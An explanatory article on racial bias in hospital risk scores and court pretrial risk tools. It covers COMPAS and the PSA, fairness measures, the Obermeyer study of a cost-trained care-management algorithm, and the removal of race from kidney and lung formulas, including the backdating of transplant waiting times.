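# Racial bias in clinical AI and court risk assessment tools

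## What are these tools, and what counts as racial bias in them?

Hospitals use predictions about which patients will get worse or need extra care, and courts use predictions about whether a defendant will return for a hearing or be arrested again in the meantime. These predictions usually come from a statistical model that compares the person with the records of many earlier people and returns a risk score, a number or category that ranks people by the predicted chance of an outcome. The models range from sums that can be done on paper to neural networks. For about a decade, researchers, journalists and lawyers, mostly in the United States, have argued over whether such tools treat racial groups differently. They disagree partly because they use the word "bias" to mean different things.

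### Tools in the clinic

The simplest clinical tool is a formula. A doctor enters a few values, such as a blood test result, age and sex, and gets an estimate of how well an organ works. That estimate can determine a diagnosis, a drug dose or a referral. Some formulas have included a race adjustment, a term that changes the result according to the patient's recorded race.

Hospital risk scores take in more data and run in the background of the electronic health record. By 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive models inside their record systems, most often to predict how an inpatient's illness would progress and next most often to identify patients at home who needed follow-up. Staff use the scores mainly to decide which patients get attention, such as whom a nurse visits first or whom a care manager phones. Among the hospitals with such models, 74% had checked at least some of them for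 bias, and 57% had checked all or most.

Image classifiers take a scan or photograph and return a finding, such as a suspected tumour, for a specialist to confirm or reject. They make up most of the list of AI-enabled medical devices authorised by the FDA, the US regulator. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) gives the total as 1,614 devices in September 2026, and Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026) reports that imaging devices made up nearly 80% of an earlier, shorter version of the list. The true number of authorised AI-enabled devices is probably higher, since the FDA compiles the list mainly by searching devices' public summaries for AI-related terms.

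None of the 1,614 devices runs on a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, but language models are used elsewhere in medicine. In 2024, 31.5% of US hospitals had generative AI, which produces text or images, in their record systems, and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, from early 2026, 72% of physicians used at least one AI tool in their practice. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, while 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) describes another survey, in which more than half of physicians reported daily use by November. Nearly half of US adults do not know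 whether AI has played a part in their care, according to *Most Americans want providers to disclose AI use* (Mukherjee, 2026).

### Tools in court

Court tools are older in design. The best known is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by Northpointe, now called Equivant. It combines a person's criminal record with a long questionnaire and returns separate scales for separate risks. Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) sets the cut points for the failure-to-appear scale at 1–4 for low, 5–7 for medium and 8–10 for high. A low score means clearly below average, so the number ranks a person against others and is not a probability. According to Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019), the company's researchers developed its pretrial scale from 2,831 felony defendants in one Michigan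 county. Northpointe first built COMPAS to help corrections departments manage their cases, and courts later began using it in sentencing, according to *Risk Assessment*, a guide from the criminal justice news outlet The Appeal.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) does not use a questionnaire. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed it, and courts use it for free. *How the PSA Works*, a guide from APPR, which helps courts adopt the tool, lists its nine factors: age at arrest, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge is pending, three kinds of earlier conviction, missed hearings in the past two years, older missed hearings, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. Race is not a factor. The PSA uses these factors to estimate three outcomes before trial: a missed hearing, a new arrest, and a new arrest for violence. The points assigned to each factor are public.

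Both tools help judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial and on what conditions. Other scores inform sentencing, probation and parole, as Brookings' *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice* explains. National counts of these tools are several years old, and the newer evidence is local. Mapping Pretrial Injustice, a database from around 2019, found common national pretrial tools in 11 entire states and 178 other counties. APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment* names four states that adopted the PSA statewide (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) and reports hundreds of thousands of PSA assessments a year. By December 2025, the PSA had reached 12 of New Mexico's 13 judicial districts, according to *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025). COMPAS is also still in use. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo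 County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026) tests four years of its scores at that New Mexico jail.

Recent advances in AI have hardly changed these tools. Atkinson and Casagrande (2026), in *Efficiency vs. Equity*, reviewed 56 studies of US court tools and found none that reported deep neural networks or language models producing risk scores in a courtroom. The most common technique in the studies was logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each input a fixed weight.

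### From record to decision

The PSA's new-arrest score makes a good case to follow from start to finish, because its workings are public.

The developers began by collecting about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions. Such records describe what police and courts did, which is not quite the same as what defendants did. If police concentrate on certain groups and neighbourhoods, those groups will be overrepresented in the records. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) calls this a biased sample in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*. The records also lack outcomes for defendants who were jailed until trial, because no one could observe what they would have done if released. Where judges were less willing to release members of one racial group, the outcome data for that group come from a more carefully selected set of people.

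The label is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Here it is any new arrest during pretrial release, including a citation or summons. Courts care about new crimes, and arrest is a proxy for them, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for another. The Appeal points out that many crimes lead to no arrest and that the police arrest people who have committed no crime. Medical labels can have the same problem, for instance when cost is used as a proxy for illness. A label can also reflect the prejudice of the people who produced it. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applicants, using its own past admission decisions as examples. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the earlier selectors had.

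The developers then measure how strongly each input is associated with the label and assign points accordingly. Seven of the PSA's nine factors count towards the new-arrest score, and a conversion table turns the total into a number from 1 to 6. Race can affect the score even when it is not an input, because other inputs may correlate closely with it. The studies in Atkinson and Casagrande's review identify ZIP code, income, education, employment history, number of police stops and first name as such proxies. The PSA uses none of these, but it does use past convictions and pending charges, which depend partly on where the police looked for crime.

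A risk score affects decisions through a threshold, the score at which the decision changes. Each jurisdiction that uses the PSA draws up its own matrix matching scores to release conditions, so the same score can lead to different treatment in neighbouring counties. If long criminal records are more common in one group, a single threshold will flag a larger share of that group. The labels attached to thresholds can also mislead. "High risk" in these tools means higher risk than other defendants, and often a person with that label will still probably commit no crime while on release. In the two New Mexico districts where Severson and colleagues trusted the data, about 60% of defendants in the highest category for new arrests stayed free of new criminal activity, compared with 92% in the lowest. For the federal courts' own pretrial tool, The Appeal reports that fewer than 20% of the top risk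 group face a new charge while on release.

Finally, a judge decides. The judge sees the score along with the facts of the case, both sides' arguments and perhaps the defendant's job and family ties, and may disregard the score. Race can affect the outcome again here if judges follow the score for some defendants and override it for others. Doctors can likewise disregard an alert on a screen.

### Counting the errors

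Claims about unequal treatment mostly rest on a few measures, which can be defined with one hypothetical table. Suppose a tool sorts 100 released defendants, and the court later checks which of them were rearrested.

| | New arrest | No new arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of the group in which the recorded outcome occurs (40 of 100, or 40%). The false positive rate is the share of people without a new arrest whom the tool flagged (20 of 60, or 33%). The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool failed to flag (10 of 40, or 25%). The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who had a new arrest (30 of 50, or 60%).

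Checking calibration requires comparing at least two groups. In the table, 60% of flagged people and 20% (10 of 50) of the rest were arrested again. If the 100 people include Black and white defendants, the score is calibrated when those two percentages hold for each group separately, so that a given score corresponds to the same rate of new arrests in both groups.

Two of these measures use the same 20 wrongly flagged people but divide by different totals. Those 20 are a third of everyone who stayed free of arrest and 40% of everyone flagged. Much of the dispute over COMPAS arose because the news organisation ProPublica compared false positive and false negative rates by race, while Northpointe compared how often high scorers of each race had a new arrest. When base rates differ between groups, a tool can look fair on one measure and unfair on the other.

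A stricter threshold flags fewer people, which generally means fewer false positives and more false negatives. Which error does more harm depends on what happens to the people flagged. In a pretrial court, they may be detained, and The Appeal notes that a false positive can lead to someone losing a job and make a conviction more likely. In a hospital, flagged patients often get help, so the greater concern is the sick patients the tool misses.

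### Four meanings of bias

All of these comparisons require a record of each person's race, which in these datasets is a social category, not a biological measurement. Either the patient or defendant selected it on a form, or a clerk, nurse or officer entered it based on the person's appearance. Zuiderveen Borgesius uses the word "race" because the law does, but rejects theories that separate human races exist. The entries can be wrong, can differ between offices, and are often missing. Severson and colleagues lacked race and ethnicity data for 64.6% of their New Mexico sample, so they could not test whether the PSA worked equally well across racial groups there.

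People who call a tool biased may mean that it uses race as an input. This is the easiest charge to check, because it only requires a list of the inputs. Some medical formulas adjust for race, while the PSA does not use it. Leaving race out may not mean much, since other inputs can act as proxies for it, and including it may not always be harmful. People usually defend group inputs on the grounds of accuracy. For example, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, so a score that ignored sex would tend to overstate women's risk. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted gender as an input to COMPAS in 2016 for that reason.

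Others use bias to mean unequal errors, where the false positive rate, the false negative rate or the positive predictive value differs between groups, or the score is not calibrated. Anyone with scores, outcomes and recorded race can test for this without seeing inside the tool, which helps explain why so many studies of commercial products do so.

A third complaint is that the label mismeasures one group. Brookings gives the example of marijuana, which Black and white Americans have used at roughly equal rates. Courts have convicted Black Americans of possession more often, so a model trained to predict possession convictions will rate them as higher risk for the same conduct. The error measures cannot reveal this because they are calculated as if the label were correct. In the table above, some of the 40 people in the "not flagged, no new arrest" cell may have committed crimes that the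 police never noticed. If those people mostly belong to one group, the tool can be perfectly calibrated for arrests and still be wrong about crime. APPR's statement that the PSA predicts well across all racial and ethnic groups is about missed hearings and arrests, so it does not answer this complaint.

Finally, bias can mean unequal results, as when judges detain more people from one group or a hospital enrols fewer of them in a care programme. The US legal term for this effect, when a neutral rule produces it, is disparate impact. The most disputed point is whether unequal results are a fault in the tool. If one group is sicker, a good tool should refer more people from that group for extra care. In the debate over court tools, the law professor Sandra Mayson, quoted in The Appeal, traces any racial differences in crime rates to long-standing social and economic inequality. On that view,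 a tool could predict accurately and still make new defendants bear the effects of past injustice.

Counts of how many studies "find bias" mix these meanings. Atkinson and Casagrande report that 79% of the literature they reviewed concluded that AI and machine learning can or do contribute to biased risk assessment, but those studies did not use a common definition of bias. Of the 44 studies that reached this conclusion, 32 cited the same COMPAS records from a single Florida county. Those records are now more than ten years old, and Atkinson and Casagrande doubt that they represent the tools American courts use today.

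## How did a hospital algorithm underrate the needs of Black patients?

One of the best-documented cases of racial bias in a clinical risk score involves a commercial product that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The developer had trained the model to predict the cost of a patient's future care, which it did about equally well for both groups without using race as an input. The problem was the choice of cost as the training label, because hospitals treated the score as a measure of how much care a patient needed.

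The paper does not name the product, but Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, which UnitedHealth Group's health services arm, Optum, sells to hospitals. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers use such tools on about 200 million people in the United States each year.

### Choosing patients for extra care

Care management programmes give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals have to choose whom to enrol. Ideally they would pick the patients whose health would improve most, but that is hard to estimate, so they assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Developers then try to predict who those patients are.

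Obermeyer and colleagues studied primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Their main sample had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white and no other race or ethnicity. Of these patients, 71.2% had commercial insurance and the rest had Medicare, the federal insurance mainly for older people. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment in the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who received information about each patient and decided whether the programme would help.

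Unlike most outside researchers who study commercial tools, this team also had the algorithm's inputs and knew which label the developer had used, so it could look for the cause of a disparity as well as measure it.

### Equal scores, unequal health

The researchers compared the health of Black and white patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients.

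A count of diagnoses can miss illnesses, because a condition enters the record only if a doctor finds it. Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.31 a year against 4.94), so the count may have missed more of their illnesses. The researchers therefore looked at laboratory results and vital signs too. Black patients had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, anaemia and cholesterol than white patients with the same score. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. The researchers used earlier trials and long-term studies to calculate that gaps of this size correspond to differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30% respectively.

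To estimate how the health gap affected enrolment, the researchers simulated a score without it. They took the white patient just above the threshold and the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the two patients nearest the threshold were equally healthy. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of patients identified for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%.

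The last two figures are the percentages of patients above the threshold who were Black, so 17.7% is not the share of Black patients who received help. The 46.5% is a poor guide to what a better score would achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year in question, which no forecast can predict exactly. It also never replaced a healthier white patient with a sicker white one.

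The bias became visible only when the researchers compared the score with a measure of illness. Someone who compared only selection rates might have concluded that the score favoured Black patients, because they made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of the patients originally selected.

### Why an accurate cost forecast was a biased forecast of need

The model used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. Its predictions were calibrated or nearly calibrated for both Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

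But the relationship between cost and illness differed by race. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients. Among patients with the same specific illnesses, the gap was $1,144. Before adjusting for illness, Black patients in the sample cost more than white patients ($8,442 against $7,540), but they had more chronic conditions (1.90 against 1.20).

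Suppose a hospital offers extra care to every patient whose predicted cost for the next year is above $9,000. A white patient and a Black patient each have four chronic conditions, but the white patient will cost $9,800 and the Black patient $8,000, because the Black patient sees specialists less often. Even if a model predicts both costs exactly, the hospital will choose the white patient and pass over the Black patient, who is just as ill.

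Now suppose that each further condition adds $1,800 to a patient's yearly costs. The Black patient would need a fifth condition to reach $9,800 and get the same score as the white patient with four. An auditor who checked the forecasts against the bills would find no error, but comparing the health of patients with equal scores would show that the Black patient had one more condition. The researchers found a gap of about this size at the enrolment threshold.

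The model could underrate Black patients' needs even without data on race, because its inputs included the previous year's procedures and costs. A patient who saw few specialists one year will probably have low specialist bills the next. Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped, because it would have reproduced the gap in spending more closely.

Obermeyer and colleagues draw on earlier research for two broad explanations of why hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Poverty makes it harder to use health care, even with insurance, because of distance, transport, work and child care. Race can also matter more directly, through discrimination by doctors or Black patients' lower trust in the health system. In a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or white primary care doctor, those who saw a Black doctor took up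 significantly more of the recommended preventive care. The hospital's data fit these explanations, since Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

### What happened when the label changed

If the label caused the bias, a different label should reduce it. The researchers tested this by training three new models on the hospital's data. All three used the same method, left out race, and differed only in the label. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table shows what the 3% of patients with the highest scores accounted for under each model, in data not used in training.

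| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but none did badly on the others. The racial make-up of the top group varied much more, with the Black share nearly doubling from the first model to the last. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have had little reason to prefer one label to another. The 26.7% Black share is a more realistic guide than the simulated 46.5% to what a hospital could gain by changing the label, because it comes from a model that made real forecasts.

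Using cost had some justification, because these programmes exist partly to save money, and cost data are plentiful and easy to measure. The Society of Actuaries also judged accuracy by how well tools predicted cost when it compared the ten most widely used. But Obermeyer and colleagues argue that the programmes work mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that send people to hospital, and that they increase spending on primary care and help at home. If that is right, avoidable costs or chronic conditions fit the programmes' purpose better than total cost. None of these three labels measures how much a patient would gain from the programme, so the choice still rests on the assumption that sicker patients gain more.

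### The developer's response

The researchers contacted the developer only after finishing their analysis. The developer repeated the analysis on its own national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the sample, inputs and training process the same. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. They planned to keep working together, without payment to the researchers, and to include the improvements in a later version of the product.

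In public the company was more defensive. In a statement reproduced in Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, Optum thanked the researchers for confirming that the model predicted cost well, but called their conclusions "misleading". It said the cost model was one of many pieces of information used to choose patients, and that the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient. UnitedHealth told the Star Tribune that the product used more than 600 clinical measures to identify gaps in care, which hospitals and doctors could then address.

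The first part of this reply is true but does not answer the criticism. The researchers agreed that the score predicted cost accurately, but objected to using it to find the patients with the greatest needs. The company's point about doctors is stronger, because doctors had a say in enrolment and could have corrected the score, but the study's data suggest that they corrected it very little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each percentile of the score, at the same rates, the figure would have been 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each percentile would have raised it to 26.9%. These simulations leave out many things that affect enrolment, such as whether a patient agrees to join.

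New York's financial services and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive on October 25, 2019, the day the paper appeared in print. They asked the company to show that Impact Pro was not racially discriminatory or to stop using it.

### Using patients' pain as the label

Changing a label can also uncover needs that doctors have missed. In his slides *Algorithms Can Fight Bias*, Obermeyer presents an experiment on knee pain that he, Emma Pierson and three other researchers published in *Nature Medicine* in 2021.

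Radiologists usually grade osteoarthritis of the knee from an X-ray, on the five-level Kellgren–Lawrence scale. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. One explanation is that the extra pain comes from outside the knee, such as from stress or poor access to treatment. Another is that the scale misses some of the damage that causes pain. It dates from 1957, and the original studies were of coal miners in Lancashire, England. A model trained to match radiologists' grades would miss the same things as the radiologists, so the team trained its model to predict the pain that patients reported.

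The researchers used X-rays from 4,172 patients in a US study of people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it, and tested the model on 1,295 patients held out of training. On a 100-point pain scale, Black patients scored 10.6 points worse than other patients. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced this gap by only 9%, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the model's prediction reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points. Since the model's only input was the X-ray, the researchers concluded that much of the unexplained pain came from something physical in the knee.

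Both the label and the mix of patients in the training data mattered. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training data, the model explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the radiologists' grade did. Models trained on diverse sets of the same size explained 4.9 times as much on average.

The result could affect treatment, because patients with more severe grades are more likely to receive knee replacements. The researchers simulated a rule that made patients eligible for surgery if they had both severe pain and severe osteoarthritis. The share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22% when the model's measure of severity replaced the radiologists' grade. The study did not try the rule in a hospital or test whether the additional patients would have benefited from surgery.

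There is also some doubt about what the model learned. It explained only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade, and the researchers could not tell which features of the knee it relied on. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) give a reason for caution. They trained models on knee X-rays from the same collection to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, and the predictions were surprisingly accurate, according to Dartmouth Health, where the work took place. A knee cannot show what someone avoids eating or drinking, so the models must have picked up on incidental patterns in the images. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports that these models used ResNet18, the same network design as the pain study.

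Pierson's team had looked for such shortcuts. In one check, they trained the model on patients from four of the study's five recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. On average, the model's predictions still accounted for 31% of the racial gap in pain, compared with 7% for the radiologists' grade. Patterns specific to one site therefore cannot explain most of the result, though other shortcuts remain possible.

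### Cost and use of care as labels today

There is little evidence on how many products still use cost as a label. Some vendors have used it alongside other outcomes. Arcadia, a competitor of Optum, responded to the 2019 study by describing its own score, which combines predictions of total medical expense, avoidable emergency visits and unplanned hospital admissions. The researchers' experiments suggest that adding avoidable care to the prediction should reduce the bias. But all three of Arcadia's labels measure the care patients use, so a sick person who stays away from the hospital adds nothing to any of them.

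Hospital readmission is another common label of this type. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) notes that hospitals still have no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether their models will worsen disparities. A model's inputs can also reflect how much care patients use. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury helped predict strokes. These have no medical connection to stroke and mainly identify people who see doctors often.

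An organisation may have good reasons to predict cost for one purpose but not for another. An insurer quoted in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (2023) used algorithms both in care management and in actuarial work, which estimates what its members will cost. Cost is the right thing to predict when setting a budget, but the 2019 study shows that using it to choose patients can cause harm.

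Most US hospitals with predictive models report checking at least some of them for bias, but comparing Impact Pro's predictions with actual costs would not have revealed any. The readmission checklist instead has reviewers ask whether the predicted outcome is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) presents AEquity, a statistical test for the same purpose. Its developers applied it to three labels in a claims dataset (total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions) and found that 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data, were enough to identify the least biased one.

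Whether hospitals run such tests depends largely on the people who buy and oversee the tools. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, Runquist (2026) argues that health systems are adopting AI faster than they are building the governance needed to detect inequity, and offers a checklist to use before buying and sample contract terms for vendors. Runquist also points out that the evidence is most extensive for bias against Black patients and has gaps for other groups. The 2019 study has the same limit, since its main analysis compared only Black and white patients. Obermeyer discussed the industry's progress since that study in KFF's podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (June 2026).

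## What changed when race was removed from medical formulas?

Impact Pro underrated Black patients' needs without using race as an input, but other medical formulas used race explicitly. Until 2021, the standard US estimates of kidney function were 16% to 21% higher for a patient recorded as Black than for anyone else with the same blood test result, age and sex. Lung tests compared Black patients with a lower norm. Professional bodies have since recommended race-free versions of both, and the US transplant system has tried to compensate patients whom the old kidney formulas disadvantaged.

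### How the kidney formulas used race

The kidneys filter waste out of the blood, and the glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume they filter per minute. Measuring it directly requires an intravenous infusion and timed blood and urine samples. Instead, laboratories usually measure creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly. A formula combines the creatinine level with the patient's age and sex to give an estimated GFR (eGFR). Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease when the eGFR stays below 60 for three months, and they use lower cut-offs when deciding on specialist care, drug doses and transplants.

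Two older formulas for estimating kidney function adjusted for race. The 1999 MDRD formula, named after the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease study, multiplied the estimate by 1.21 for Black patients. Its 2009 successor, CKD-EPI, came from the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration and used a multiplier of 1.159.

Near a cut-off, the multiplier could decide what care a patient received. In the United States, people with advanced kidney disease can start building up time on the transplant waiting list once their eGFR falls to 20. Suppose a patient's creatinine, age and sex give an estimate of 18. A white patient would qualify, but the 2009 formula raised a Black patient's estimate to 18 × 1.159 = 20.9, so the waiting time did not start until the unadjusted estimate had dropped to about 17.3. If kidney function declines by 2 points a year, the Black patient would start building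 up time about 16 months later than the white patient.

*Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) traces the multipliers to the data behind each formula. The MDRD team used data from 1,628 patients in a trial of diet and blood pressure control, where staff had assigned ethnicity by skin colour. Black patients had higher creatinine than white patients with the same measured GFR, age and sex. The team attributed this to greater muscle mass, citing studies that had unrepresentative samples and no validated way of measuring muscle. The CKD-EPI team pooled ten studies and found that measured GFR averaged 15.9% higher among Black participants than among others with the same creatinine, age and sex. Race served as a proxy for muscle mass, which neither formula included.

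The multiplier therefore described a real average difference in the data, but the data did not represent Black people in general. Many of the Black participants came from one study of people with high blood pressure but not diabetes, nearly half of whom had incomes below $15,000 a year. It is unknown why the Black participants had higher creatinine, though diet may have contributed. The formulas also performed poorly in South Africa and Ghana, and the multiplier substantially overestimated kidney function in two groups of people of African descent living in Europe.

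### The 2021 formula

In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force, which spent ten months weighing the options, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*. The simplest option was to keep the 2009 formula and drop the multiplier. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* estimated that this would classify another 981,038 Black adults as having chronic kidney disease, raising the share with the disease from 5.8% to 10.4%. The task force instead recommended a new version of CKD-EPI, which its developers had fitted to the same patients as the 2009 formula, without race as a variable.

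The new estimates of kidney function fall between the two old ones. For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.5 mg/dL, the 2009 formula gives 20.8 if his record lists him as Black and 17.9 if it does not. The 2021 formula gives 19.2 in both cases. On average, it slightly overestimates kidney function in people who are not Black and underestimates it in Black people, according to *Cystatin C*, a review of kidney markers.

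About two-thirds of clinical laboratories had switched to race-free equations for estimating kidney function (GFR) by July 2026, a pharmacist at the National Kidney Foundation told HCPLive (2026). McGovern (2026) describes adoption by health systems as uneven in *From Equation to Equity*. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) notes that language models asked how to estimate GFR have often repeated the race-based equations.

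### Giving back waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for US transplants, banned race-based formulas for new listings in July 2022. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* points out that this did not help Black patients already on the list. That December, the OPTN's board voted unanimously to backdate their waiting time, and the change took effect on January 5, 2023, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*.

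Transplant centres had a year to search their records for the earliest test on which a Black patient's race-based estimate was above 20 and the race-free estimate was 20 or below. The date of that test became the new start of the patient's waiting time.

Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published a study of the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. It covered 181,314 transplant candidates, 31.1% of them Black (HealthDay, 2026). Between January 2023 and June 2025, 21,119 candidates received a correction to their waiting time. The median gain was 1.7 years, and the total was 51,061 years. The average wait for a kidney is three to five years (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so a gain of 1.7 years could move a patient far up the list.

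The researchers estimated the effect on transplants with an interrupted time series, which tracks a rate over time to see whether it jumps when a policy begins. The rate rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates, while the change among all other candidates was 0.6 per 1,000 and not statistically significant. Rates then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 listings a month in both groups, so the correction probably didn't cause the decline. The medical news site ConsultantLive reports that transplants from deceased donors increased among Black candidates, while those from living donors did not change significantly. This is consistent with the correction causing the increase, because waiting time affects who gets a deceased donor's kidney.

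The evidence is limited because the data cover only one year before the policy, starting in January 2022, and that year includes the July 2022 ban on race-based listing. The stable rate for other candidates also does not prove that the correction did them no harm. Khazanchi cautioned that more kidneys may have become available in those years (Oza, 2026, *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*).

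Many Black candidates received no correction. In the policy's first year, waiting time changed for 32% of Black candidates' listings, according to CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus. In *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) followed 274 Black patients whom the national system had identified as possible candidates at a large Chicago transplant centre. Of these, 109 gained waiting time, including one who gained 21 years. The centre's records had no qualifying test results for 104, while 26 had already received a transplant, 26 were no longer on the list, and nine had died. People who first learn they have kidney disease when they need emergency dialysis may have no earlier test to submit. The correction therefore favours patients who already had regular care, a drawback that Khazanchi also acknowledges.

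### Lung tests and their norms

Spirometry is a breathing test that measures how much air a person can blow out, in total and in the first second. Doctors compare the result with the value expected in healthy people of the same age, sex and height. The 2012 equations from the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI) also had separate versions by race, with lower expected values for Black patients.

Suppose a Black patient blows out 3.0 litres. If the norm for Black patients is 3.5 litres, the result is 86% of the expected value. If the norm is 3.8 litres for everyone, it is 79%. With a cut-off of 80%, the patient's lungs count as impaired only under the shared norm.

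*Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity* (Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues, 2025) describes how race entered the rules for workers' compensation. An influential 1974 study of 244 men exposed to asbestos found lower average lung values in healthy Black men than in healthy white men. It also found no racial difference in the breathing capacity needed for a set level of exercise, which is a reason not to use race when judging ability to work. But by 1984 the American Medical Association's guide to rating impairment included a fixed adjustment for Black people. In the 1990s the manufacturer Owens Corning argued that Black workers in Baltimore could not join an asbestos lawsuit because they did not meet race-specific criteria for impairment. A judge rejected the argument in 1999.

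In April 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended a single set of norms, GLI Global. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* explains that these norms are a weighted average of the old race-specific equations. They are "race-neutral" only in that doctors apply the same ones to everyone.

Removing race from lung function formulas increases diagnoses among Black patients. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* found that the number of Black people classified as having restriction, a pattern of reduced lung capacity, rose by nearly 40%. More than 10% of Black people in the study were newly classified as having restriction, and more than 20% moved to a more severe category. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* found that, at a laboratory serving a diverse population,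 normal results became less common among Black patients and more common among white and Hispanic patients.

It is harder to tell whether the new diagnoses are correct. Kidney formulas can be checked against measured GFR, but Vyas and Levy (2026) point out in *From Recommendation to Reality* that lung function has no equivalent standard, so researchers look at what happens to patients over time. Black patients whose results changed from normal to abnormal later lost lung function faster, which suggests that the new norms detect real disease. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* cites earlier studies in which race-adjusted norms were no better at predicting clinical events or complications after surgery.

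A worse result can also do harm. Vyas and Levy describe a study suggesting that surgeons may be less willing to remove lung cancers from Black patients whose results look worse under the new norms. Those patients could miss out on an operation that might cure them, even though their lungs have not changed. A lower result could also count against Black workers if an employer uses the test to judge fitness for a job.

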